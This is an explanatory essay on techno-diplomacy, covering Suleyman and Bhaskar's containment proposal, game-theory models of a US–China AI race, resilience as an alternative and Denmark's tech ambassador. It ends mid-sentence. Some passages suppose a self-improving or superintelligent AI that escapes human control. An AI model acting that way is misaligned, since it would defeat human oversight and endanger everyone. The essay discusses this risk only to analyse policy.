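# Techno-diplomacy: proposals for technology diplomats, bilateral deals and a global institution to contain dangerous technologies

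## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Techno-diplomacy is diplomacy that aims to keep dangerous technologies under human control across national borders. Its advocates are mainly concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones. A government can license or ban a technology on its own territory, but it cannot stop someone abroad from making a dangerous product. Some control therefore has to come from agreements between states, including states that distrust each other.

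The best-known version of the proposal comes from *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 bestseller by Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. Most of the book explains why powerful technologies spread and what may go wrong when they do. Diplomacy is one of ten steps in the last numbered chapter, where Suleyman and Bhaskar call for work with adversaries, initiatives between pairs of states and a new global institution devoted to technology.

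### Containment and the four features

All ten steps are meant to achieve what the book calls containment, which is the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. The glossary in Suleyman and Bhaskar's 2025 paperback adds the ability to monitor. They usually mean something milder than a shutdown, such as stopping one particular use, redirecting a line of research or denying access to people who would do harm. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an excerpt from the book, compares containment to a set of guardrails. On this account, sealing a technology off completely is a last resort for things like rogue malware and engineered pathogens.

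The book also uses the word for the technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that are supposed to produce this ability. Governments could sign a treaty and set up an inspectorate, and so have the mechanisms, but still be unable to stop anything. The proposal should therefore be judged by the first meaning, which is the stricter test.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that four features make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than most earlier technologies. One is general use. In 2020 an AI system searched through 100 million molecules and found halicin, the first antibiotic discovered with machine learning. The same kind of system could, in principle, look for molecules that kill people. Specialists call a technology "dual-use" when it has both civilian and military or harmful uses, but Suleyman and Bhaskar prefer "omni-use" because they think two categories understate the range.

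Another is very fast development, which the book calls "hyper-evolution". Its clearest measure is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. The compute used for the largest training runs grew roughly a billionfold in less than ten years.

In the proposal, asymmetric impact means that a small actor can do damage out of all proportion to its size. The example given is the DNA synthesizer, which prints strands of DNA to order. It costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. Suleyman heard about it at a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, where a professor said that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others at the seminar objected that such diseases must be difficult to make, and that somebody could surely lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman attributes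 their reaction to "pessimism aversion", a tendency to look away from dark possibilities. That may well describe their mood, but it doesn't answer their objections about how hard the work is and how good the safeguards could be.

The last feature is growing autonomy, meaning that systems act with less and less human direction. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an early, harmless example. It first learned from 150,000 games between human experts, then played millions of games against copies of itself and found strategies that the best human players had not thought of. DeepMind set the goal but did not choose the moves. The book presents autonomy as the newest of the four features because most technologies have had some range of uses and given small actors some added power, but few have operated without constant supervision.

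Each feature complicates negotiation in a different way. A ban on a general-purpose technology forbids the good uses along with the bad, and a fast-moving technology may make a treaty's text outdated. If individuals can do great harm, an agreement among governments doesn't cover everyone who could cause it. If a system is autonomous, even a party acting in good faith could fail to keep its promise, because it does not fully control the system.

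### The ten steps

The authors write that containing AI and synthetic biology is not possible in the world as it stands, but that it must be made possible. Mitcham and Fuchs estimate in their 2024 review, *AI's Wave*, that three-quarters of the book is devoted to the first claim. The ten steps are an attempt to make containment possible.

Suleyman and Bhaskar arrange the steps as concentric circles, starting close to the technology and moving outwards. The inner ones are technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, audits of AI systems and laboratories, the use of choke points such as advanced chips to slow development, a bigger role for critics in building the technology, and companies that pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The outer ones are governments that understand and regulate technology better, alliances between states, a culture of admitting failures,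 popular movements, and finally coherence among the other nine. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not expect any one step to be enough alone.

The stated aim of the seventh step, "Alliances", is to harmonise laws and programmes across countries. The book argues that "there is no path to technological safety without working with your adversaries" and asks for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty". The authors encourage bilateral initiatives, which are arrangements between two states and can range from a hotline to a treaty. They also propose a new kind of global institution for technology. They would start with an AI Audit Authority, which would examine AI systems but would not itself regulate, build or control anything.

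The wider programme of techno-diplomacy also includes a corps of technology diplomats and a "lender of last resort" for technology, by analogy with a central bank that lends in a panic when nobody else will. Published extracts from the "Alliances" step contain neither phrase, and it is unconfirmed whether the book uses either one.

The book takes a mixed view of the nuclear treaty as a precedent. It credits the nuclear powers' deliberate policy of non-proliferation with limiting the spread of the weapons, and adds that their cost and complexity helped. It lists other partial successes, including the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But it doesn't count any of these as true containment, because each dealt with a narrow technology rather than a general-purpose one. By the book's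 own account, then, diplomats have never achieved the kind of containment that the seventh step calls for.

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic", though they are kinder to the sixth and seventh, which they think legislators in Europe and the United States had begun to act on. On the seventh, they question whether any nation or multilateral body could detect dangerous AI development and prevent it. Detection is a matter of verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and an audit body is at least a sensible place to start. It does little for prevention, because an auditor that finds a violation still needs somebody with the power to act on the finding.

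### Suleyman's experience and interests

Suleyman had some first-hand experience of failed negotiation. Before his career in technology, he dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, he helped bring together hundreds of campaign groups and scientific experts to present a common position to 192 countries. The groups and experts could not agree on anything, and he concluded that the world's institutions were unfit for problems of this size.

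Suleyman founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he spent years trying to give outsiders some oversight of its work. He described the most painful episode in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Google announced an ethics board of nine independent members, including the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. People protested her appointment, members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman concluded that people have to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with, and he named China and the Taliban as examples. In the book's line about adversaries, he seems to apply the same view to states.

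His commercial interests are just as relevant. In 2022 he left Google to found Inflection AI, a chatbot company he was still running when the book appeared. He now heads Microsoft AI, and MFDF (2026), a forum for directors of American mutual funds, still gave that as his title in August. He is therefore proposing controls on an industry in which he has been a leading figure for more than fifteen years.

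The conflict of interest is sharpest over open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then copy and run the models, and nobody can recall the release. Suleyman told Wiblin that he saw no material danger in the open models of 2023. He worried that later generations of frontier models, the most capable of their time, could give small groups the powers of an organisation or even a state. A limit on open release would also hurt competitors who give away what his company sells. He acknowledged this, calling it "a bit of a total conflict of interest", and said he hoped other people would make the argument too.

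Wiblin also asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race that the book warns about. The company then had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training models and expected to have 22,000 by December 2023. Suleyman replied that the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that the models would be just as likely to appear if he stayed out. As the head of an AI company, he had an interest in believing this. It is also the best reason for techno-diplomacy, because if restraint by one company or one country changes nothing, only restraint by many at once could change the outcome. Since his defence of his business rests on the same premise as his case for treaties, a reader who doubts that defence has some reason to examine the case for treaties more closely.

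Not all of his proposals favour him. He wanted the law to require "scale audits", in which developers disclose the size of their latest models, and these would have applied to Inflection. He argued in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the same month, that governments should license powerful AI systems, and pointed to the strict licensing that has made aircraft so safe. Licensing burdens established firms, but it also keeps new ones out. His position has also changed. He assured Wiblin in 2023 that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, but the website on which he republishes his articles now advertises Microsoft AI's work towards a "Humanist Superintelligence". None of this refutes the proposal, but it is a good reason to judge it on its arguments and give little weight to his standing as an insider.

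### Kennan's word and Capri's

A few weeks before the book came out, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published *The AI power paradox* (2023), on the politics of AI. Suleyman returned to the subject alone in January 2024 with *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), where he traces the word "containment" to George Kennan, the American diplomat who argued early in the Cold War that the West should hold the Soviet Union within its borders through hard power and economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman wants an effort of similar breadth and duration, based on laws and treaties. He also calls for a mass movement and a change of culture inside technology companies. He mentions diplomats in only one sentence, where he wants them to work with political leaders across borders "to build bridges and address gaps".

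The essay borrows the word "containment" from Kennan but drops most of its meaning. Kennan wanted to contain a rival state, whereas Suleyman wants to contain a technology, and he says outright that his version is not competitive and does not seek a new enemy like the Soviet Union. He wants a balance between human beings and their tools. Under Kennan's doctrine, Western diplomats organised their allies against Moscow, but Suleyman's would require Washington and Beijing to be partners, since each can build what the other fears. The essay is also harsher than the book about the nuclear precedent. It holds that states have never truly contained nuclear weapons, given the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long record of accidents and close calls.

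The older meaning survives, though, in the book's own third step. The leading example of a choke point in that step is the American decision in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which Suleyman and Bhaskar liken to a declaration of war. They value such measures for the time they provide, including time to build international alliances. But the controls target China, and in the seventh step Suleyman and Bhaskar call this adversary's cooperation indispensable. Suleyman told Wiblin that he expected China to retaliate further. The two steps are compatible if the pressure persuades China to negotiate, but they conflict if it convinces Beijing that talk of safety is a cover for keeping China behind.

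That suspicion has some basis, because "techno-diplomacy" has an established second sense, which is about gaining national advantage. Capri (2020), in *The US-China race to reshape alliances, institutions and standards*, starts from techno-nationalism, the belief that a nation's security and prosperity depend on its own technological strength. He uses "techno-diplomacy" to mean how a state advances that agenda abroad, using enticements, concessions and threats to win partners and shape the standards and trade rules that others will have to follow. The similar term "tech diplomacy" is broader than either sense and covers any dealings that states have with one another or with technology companies about technology.

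The same act, such as imposing chip controls, can fit both Capri's sense and Suleyman's. A government that imposes the controls to stay ahead is practising techno-diplomacy as Capri describes it. They serve containment only if the government uses the delay they create to work on an agreement that its rival would also be willing to sign.

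## The argument for containing technology by international agreement

Suleyman's case for techno-diplomacy, in the book with Bhaskar and the article with Bremmer, rests on five premises:

1. AI and synthetic biology spread quickly and widely.
2. The worst harms they could do would cross borders.
3. National rules therefore leave gaps.
4. Rival states share enough interest in closing those gaps to reach an agreement.
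5. Existing international arrangements do not close them.

If all five are true, states have a reason to make new agreements and some chance of succeeding. They might still do better to accept that the technologies will spread and to strengthen their defences, an approach known as resilience. The argument therefore also depends on containment adding something to resilience.

### Premise 1: the technologies spread

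AI models are software, which is much easier to copy or steal than a machine. Llama-1, a large language model from Meta, leaked onto the internet in early March 2023, about a week after its debut. Bremmer and Suleyman also cite GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, which open-source teams matched within three years of its release with free models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Open models now catch up much faster, within a few months at most, according to the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

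Synthetic biology spreads more slowly. AI may make the information easier to find, but as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, anyone planning a biological attack still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical know-how. The premise is therefore stronger for AI than for synthetic biology.

A technology that spreads this fast may also be beyond the reach of any treaty, which is a problem for the rest of the argument. In his *80,000 Hours* interview, Suleyman recalled a critic who compared limiting open release to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "a very good rebuttal" and replied only that people need to have the conversation anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could enforce nuclear non-proliferation to some extent because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for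 AI, and think rival states can match the leading models within months.

A better reply than Suleyman's is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can copy it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think frontier training may still require large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor, although they admit that more efficient algorithms could change this. As long as training needs such clusters, governments could agree on what developers may train and publish, even if they can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

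### Premises 2 and 3: harms cross borders, and national rules leave gaps

An engineered virus would travel with its hosts, and malware can spread through any connected network, as the early internet worms did. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that those worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Some researchers expect much worse from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically important fields. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats losing control of such a system as a public harm, since it would threaten the developer's rivals as much as the developer.

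Premise 2 concerns only AI's worst harms. Many others are more local, and a government can deal with them itself, as when a biased hiring system turns away its citizens. The evidence on the worst harms is mostly about how they could spread. We know how a pathogen or a computer worm crosses a border, but no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, and Bremmer and Suleyman themselves call the danger of a self-directed, self-improving AI "admittedly speculative".

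They go further than saying that harm travels. On climate change, they write, success depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, whereas AI safety depends on the lowest common denominator, because a single "breakout" algorithm could do untold damage. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, one in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. A simple model shows how much difference it makes. Let p be the chance that a given country allows a disaster that affects everyone. The chance that the world avoids disaster is then the product of the countries' individual chances of preventing one:

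P(no disaster) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If ten countries each have a 99% chance of preventing disaster, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If one country's chance falls to 50%, the combined chance falls to about 46%, and it would rise only to 50% even if the other nine became perfectly safe.

The multiplication assumes that the countries' failures are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. If every developer relied on the same flawed safety technique, countries would tend to fail together, and the chance of no failure would be higher than the product. In the extreme case, if ten countries each had a 99% chance of avoiding failure and always failed together, the chance of no failure would be 99%. But a careless country can also force the others to hurry and become careless, which raises their own values of p.

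The model also fits only certain harms. When damage builds up from many small contributions, as with greenhouse gases, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If one of ten equal polluters refuses to cut its emissions, the world still gets nine-tenths of the planned reduction. Some AI harms look more like this, such as the slow loss of public trust as AI-written misinformation accumulates. An agreement among willing states would reduce those harms considerably, even if some countries stayed outside it.

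Bremmer and Suleyman's own weakest-link model doesn't support their conclusion that rules in some countries achieve little while other countries have none. Suppose the one careless country prevents disaster with probability 0.5, and the other nine have weak rules that prevent it with probability 0.9 each. The chance of avoiding disaster is then about 19%. If the nine tighten their rules and reach 0.99, it rises to 46%, even if the tenth changes nothing. National rules leave a dangerous gap, but they still reduce the risk substantially. This also helps the case for their proposal, because if their claim were true, a treaty with a single holdout would achieve little too.

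Another objection is that the calculation should include only a few countries, because most cannot build a frontier model. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, observe that this leaves cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. They analyse AI safety as a public good, which everyone can enjoy and which one person's use doesn't diminish. States are often tempted to leave others to provide such goods. But the great powers might form what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. If so, the United States and China might make the world much safer by regulating their own companies out of self-interest.

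Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that great powers making their decisions separately may set off more racing, which would undo some of the safety they provide. National rules can also disappear with the government that made them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that required companies to share safety details about powerful models and lapsed after a change of administration. A new government can abandon an international agreement too, but it then has to answer to the other parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions can usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries.

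### Premise 4: rivals share enough interest to agree

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Suppose two states each choose to restrain AI development or race. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, mutual racing 2, and a state that restrains while its rival races gets 0. Whether mutual restraint is stable depends on how much a state gets by racing alone.

| A state's choice | Its payoff if the rival restrains | Its payoff if the rival races |
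|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 2 |

If racing alone gives a state 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The state gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone gives only 3, the best choice depends on what the rival will do, and the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4q on average, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which equals q + 2. Restraint is therefore better if q is above 2/3.

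In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, promises achieve nothing, because each side does better by breaking them. Diplomats have to change the payoffs. If an agreement imposes a penalty greater than 1 on any state that races, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is best if the rival also shows restraint. With a penalty greater than 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Repetition can also help if each state threatens to race for ever once the other cheats. A state that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat deters cheating if states value each round at least a third as much as the one before. But states must also notice cheating quickly, and a cheating state must not be able to win the whole contest in one round.

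In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to cooperate. Diplomats need to change only what each side expects of the other, so verification may be enough without penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the AI race is a stag hunt, and give mutual restraint a value of 5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. With those numbers, a state does better by restraining itself if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. But they reached the 5 by raising an earlier estimate of 3 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. At 3, restraint would never be strictly better than racing.

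The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse arms build-ups in 1978, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the pessimistic version to AI. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, which is the main reason they might have to stop. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a future one.

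Once a model includes such a disaster, the result depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If mutual restraint is worth 0, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, when p is greater than W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold. A commenter pointed out that leaders who expect AI to save them from ageing may value winning far more than a strategist would.

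Roussel and colleagues work out a fuller model of a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and they compare the harm from losing control with the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm is about 1.6 times the benefit. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the harm were about 8.9 times the benefit. Between those thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, in which each would pause if the other paused and race if the other raced. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive when it may not bring victory. The model has only two players and one round,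 and it treats each state as a single rational person.

They also find a case that neither of the simple games covers, in which the leading state may want to pause while the trailing state sees a chance to catch up and races. Diplomats would then have to offer the trailing state something, because reassurance about the leading state's intentions wouldn't be enough.

Diplomacy helps least when both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, a game called deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure in each round, with a payoff of 2 for mutual unsafe development and 1 for mutual safe development. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Each side's expected score is 59 points if both play safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both play unsafe. Restraint is better for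 both if the accumulated risk is above about 13%. States that don't believe the risk is that high would have no reason to negotiate.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety. The paper focuses on two equilibria, or patterns that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone. In one the firms race, and in the other, "pacing", the leader eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Of these, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing when it is high, and both are possible at intermediate levels. Faster progress in safety favours pacing. Secrecy undermines it, because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities can build a larger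 lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, joint safety research and disclosure of capabilities would be sensible first topics for negotiation.

The argument depends on how much risk governments perceive. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), found that states tend to race when they think the gains from being first exceed the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race should already see the danger. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as these people believe, a race towards it could provoke a war between great powers or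 end in a loss of control.

Governments showed little sign of seeing it this way when the book came out. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Washington and Beijing each feared the other's lead more than any risk from the technology itself. They expected agreement to be easier on narrower matters, such as keeping powerful systems away from criminals and terrorists, or building limits into open-source models so that they don't help people design pathogens. That seems right, since neither government would have to slow its leading developers much. The two states could be in a stag hunt over terrorism while also being in a prisoner's dilemma over military AI. The evidence therefore supports premise 4 well for limited agreements but only weakly for a general halt.

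### Who would do the agreeing?

Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that Suleyman's "Apollo program" for AI safety would resemble the original. Putting a man on the moon was a daunting problem, they argue, but international AI safety would be "a wicked problem of the highest order", closer to lifting people out of poverty. They also point out that the "we" who must act in the book can mean Suleyman and Bhaskar, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity.

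The book concedes that "there is no functional 'we' here", and its answer is "let's build one", chiefly through popular movements. This answer is weak, because building a group that can act together is most of what an agreement is supposed to achieve. Gardels adds in *Containing AI In Open Societies* that these technologies weaken the legitimacy of the state and of any other authority that might control them.

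The seriousness of the problem seems to depend on whether rivals are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, they don't need to share an identity or like each other. They need good evidence of what the other side is doing, and a modest "we" of inspectors and scientists could help to supply it. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes one such group of Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, who met in Venice. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to be able to punish cheats, and scientists can't do that. Mitcham and Fuchs's charge of naivety is fair if Suleyman expects a popular movement to produce the power to punish.

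### Premise 5: existing arrangements do not close the gaps

States have taken some first steps. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. But the declaration doesn't limit what anyone may build. In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, which suggests that the tools aren't ready. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for such agreements, and the number of proposals suggests that many other people see a gap too.

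A sceptic could say that the gap exists because governments want it. States have had several years to fill it, and Bremmer and Suleyman concede that "few powerful constituencies favor containing AI". Defenders of the proposal can reply that governments often fail to provide a public good even when all would benefit, as they have with the climate. That explains the gap but doesn't show that anyone will close it. It also doesn't settle whether states need to create a new institution or only give existing bodies more authority.

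### Resilience

In his review of the book, *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, Huminski (2023) suggested that in practice governments may be able to contain only the damage a technology does. He thought a global "AI Weapons Convention" was very unlikely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) base a programme on a similar idea. They regard AI as transformative, and expect it to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad range of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

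Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend improving computer security by paying outsiders to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. Their main precedent is automated tools that have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems.

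Others have reached similar views. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that many approaches to AI risk focus on changing how developers build and release capabilities, and argue for work on society's ability to adapt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

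The great practical advantage of resilience is that a government can start building it without its rival's consent. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single choke point. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. They expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive, moving from restrictions on open-weight models to licences for each release.

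The ten countries show roughly how the two approaches combine. Suppose, for illustration, that good defences stop 80% of the disasters that would otherwise happen.

| Chance of avoiding disaster | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nine countries at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 46% | 88% |
| All ten countries at 0.99 | 90% | 98% |

On these numbers, resilience alone does almost as much good as bringing the careless country up to standard, and the two together do better than either. But this result depends heavily on the 80% figure. That figure may be reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders have decades of practice, but it is much harder to justify for a loss of control over a superintelligent system, because society might have no chance to recover and learn.

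Resilience also gives a state less to fear from restraint, because it can better withstand a rival that cheats. If defences raise its payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, then in the stag hunt above it needs only an even chance that its rival will restrain, instead of two in three. But defences also make catastrophe less frightening, which could make a government that felt well protected more willing to race. In the LessWrong model, if defences reduce the harm from nine times the value of winning to four times, the risk of catastrophe needed to make restraint worthwhile doubles from 10% to 20%.

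None of the main advocates of resilience completely rejects slowing down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that it can provide valuable time, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could help defenders prepare. But they object that this time may be only a few months, and that governments aren't using it. They blame this partly on the number of people who have to act. A president can restrict a company with one order, whereas hardening thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and coordination between agencies.

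Resilience therefore complements containment, and it matters more than containment for technologies already in wide circulation. It cannot do everything that an agreement on unreleased frontier systems might do, and some resilience measures also need diplomacy. If one country requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders and another doesn't, a customer rejected in the first can order from the second.

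## Technology diplomats and what they could do

Agreements in this field, such as one on DNA screening, need officials to negotiate them and keep them working. A technology diplomat is an official whose main job is diplomacy about technology. Titles range from tech ambassador to consul general, so the work is a better guide than the title. A consul who spends most of the week meeting AI companies on a government's behalf is a technology diplomat. Occasionally raising an issue such as chip exports is not enough to make an ambassador one.

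More than two dozen countries now have technology diplomats. Few governments seem to have appointed them to contain a dangerous technology, though, and most of their work has other aims.

### Denmark's tech ambassador

In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Indonesia, as the world's first tech ambassador. According to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017), he was to work from Silicon Valley with a global mandate. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, noted that some American technology firms were much richer than countries with which Denmark had ordinary diplomatic relations.

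Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) later gave an insider account of the decision in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age*. They argued that fast-moving technology and the influence of multinational companies had created a "diplomatic deficit". Denmark had embassies in foreign capitals, but more and more of the decisions that affected Danes were made at company headquarters. A later foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, wanted to ensure that "democratic governments set the boundaries for the tech industry".

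The government had commercial reasons too. An early official statement, published in HuffPost as *TechPlomacy*, mentioned a shortage of IT specialists and a digital trade deficit. It also described embassies as outposts that would send information home to policymakers. Klynge's tasks included attracting investment from West Coast technology companies and promoting Danish exports, according to Diplomatic Courier's *The rise of the tech ambassador*.

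Denmark was the first country to send an ambassador to an industry, but diplomacy about technology already existed. Chris Painter was the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, and Australia also appointed an ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology in 2017.

In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Updating diplomacy*, the current ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, wrote that she had learned that getting access to the right people at company headquarters takes time, and that technology companies differ from one another as much as countries do. She also found that her office was useful at home, where it made other ministries more aware of the security side of technology. The office published 21 performance indicators for its three-year strategy, so outsiders could check whether it was meeting its goals.

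The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) listed the main results in a new strategy. Danish diplomats won the support of all 27 EU member states for an EU digital diplomacy, and encouraged NATO to pay more attention to new technologies. They also led Tech for Democracy, a project with more than 200 partners from governments, industry and civil society. The project produced a pledge and over ten coalitions, which worked on problems such as online harassment and false information around elections. These are diplomatic achievements, but none limits what a company may build.

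The ambassador also moved from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen before the new strategy came out, partly to do more in Brussels, Asia and Africa, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*. The ministry's *Team*, an older web page, listed staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, but by 2026 its *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* listed only the first two. The absence of Beijing may not matter much for most of the office's work, but it is a loss for containment because China is one of the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

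### The spread of the posts

Other governments followed quickly. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Tech Diplomacy?* cites counts of 12 such positions in Europe in 2020 and 19 appointments worldwide in 2022. *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) puts the number of countries at over two dozen. The totals depend on what people count. Nordot reported in 2024 that 63 countries had some presence in Silicon Valley, but many of those offices are ordinary consulates or innovation centres.

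Two kinds of post are common. Australia, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden have appointed diplomats who focus on cyber security. They promote rules for how states should behave on computer networks, try to build confidence between governments and help other countries defend themselves. Austria, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have broader posts that connect their economies with Silicon Valley through business, technology and investment. The division isn't strict. Austrian envoys have also promoted "digital humanism", the idea that technology should serve human values, and Denmark's office does some of both.

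Eugenio Garcia, who served as Brazil's tech ambassador in the San Francisco area, wrote one of the first definitions of tech diplomacy. *Technology for Whom and for What?* (Garcia, 2025) explains that it covers relations, dialogue and negotiations about digital policy and emerging technologies, and that its participants include companies and civil society as well as states. Bjola and Kornprobst add that it is dynamic, because it has to keep adapting to fast technical change, and "polylateral", because it always involves encounters between states and technology companies, and often many other groups.

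They also distinguish it from four related practices, although real cases can overlap.

| Practice | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital diplomacy | Using digital tools to communicate and conduct foreign policy | The Indian foreign ministry's use of Twitter, now X |
| Science diplomacy | Using scientific expertise and cooperation in relations between states | The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which gave scientists a large role |
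| Cyber diplomacy | Security and responsible behaviour in computer networks | The Counter Ransomware Initiative, in which states cooperate against extortion by hackers |
| Data diplomacy | Rules for moving data between countries | The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, which covers transfers of personal data |
| Tech diplomacy | Emerging technologies in general, with companies among the participants | Denmark's tech ambassador |

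Bjola and Kornprobst think science diplomats rely on the power of knowledge, digital diplomats on the power of information, and tech diplomats on "innovation power", the ability to create new technologies, regulate them and build them into diplomacy.

Both definitions cover the topic of tech diplomacy and who takes part, but not its purpose. They include a negotiator trying to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and also a consul trying to get the developer to open an office in Vienna. A growing number of tech ambassadors is therefore weak evidence that governments are getting better at containing dangerous technologies.

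### The tasks of a containment diplomat

Suppose two governments want to stop developers from releasing AI models that could help someone design a pathogen. Their diplomats would have four tasks:

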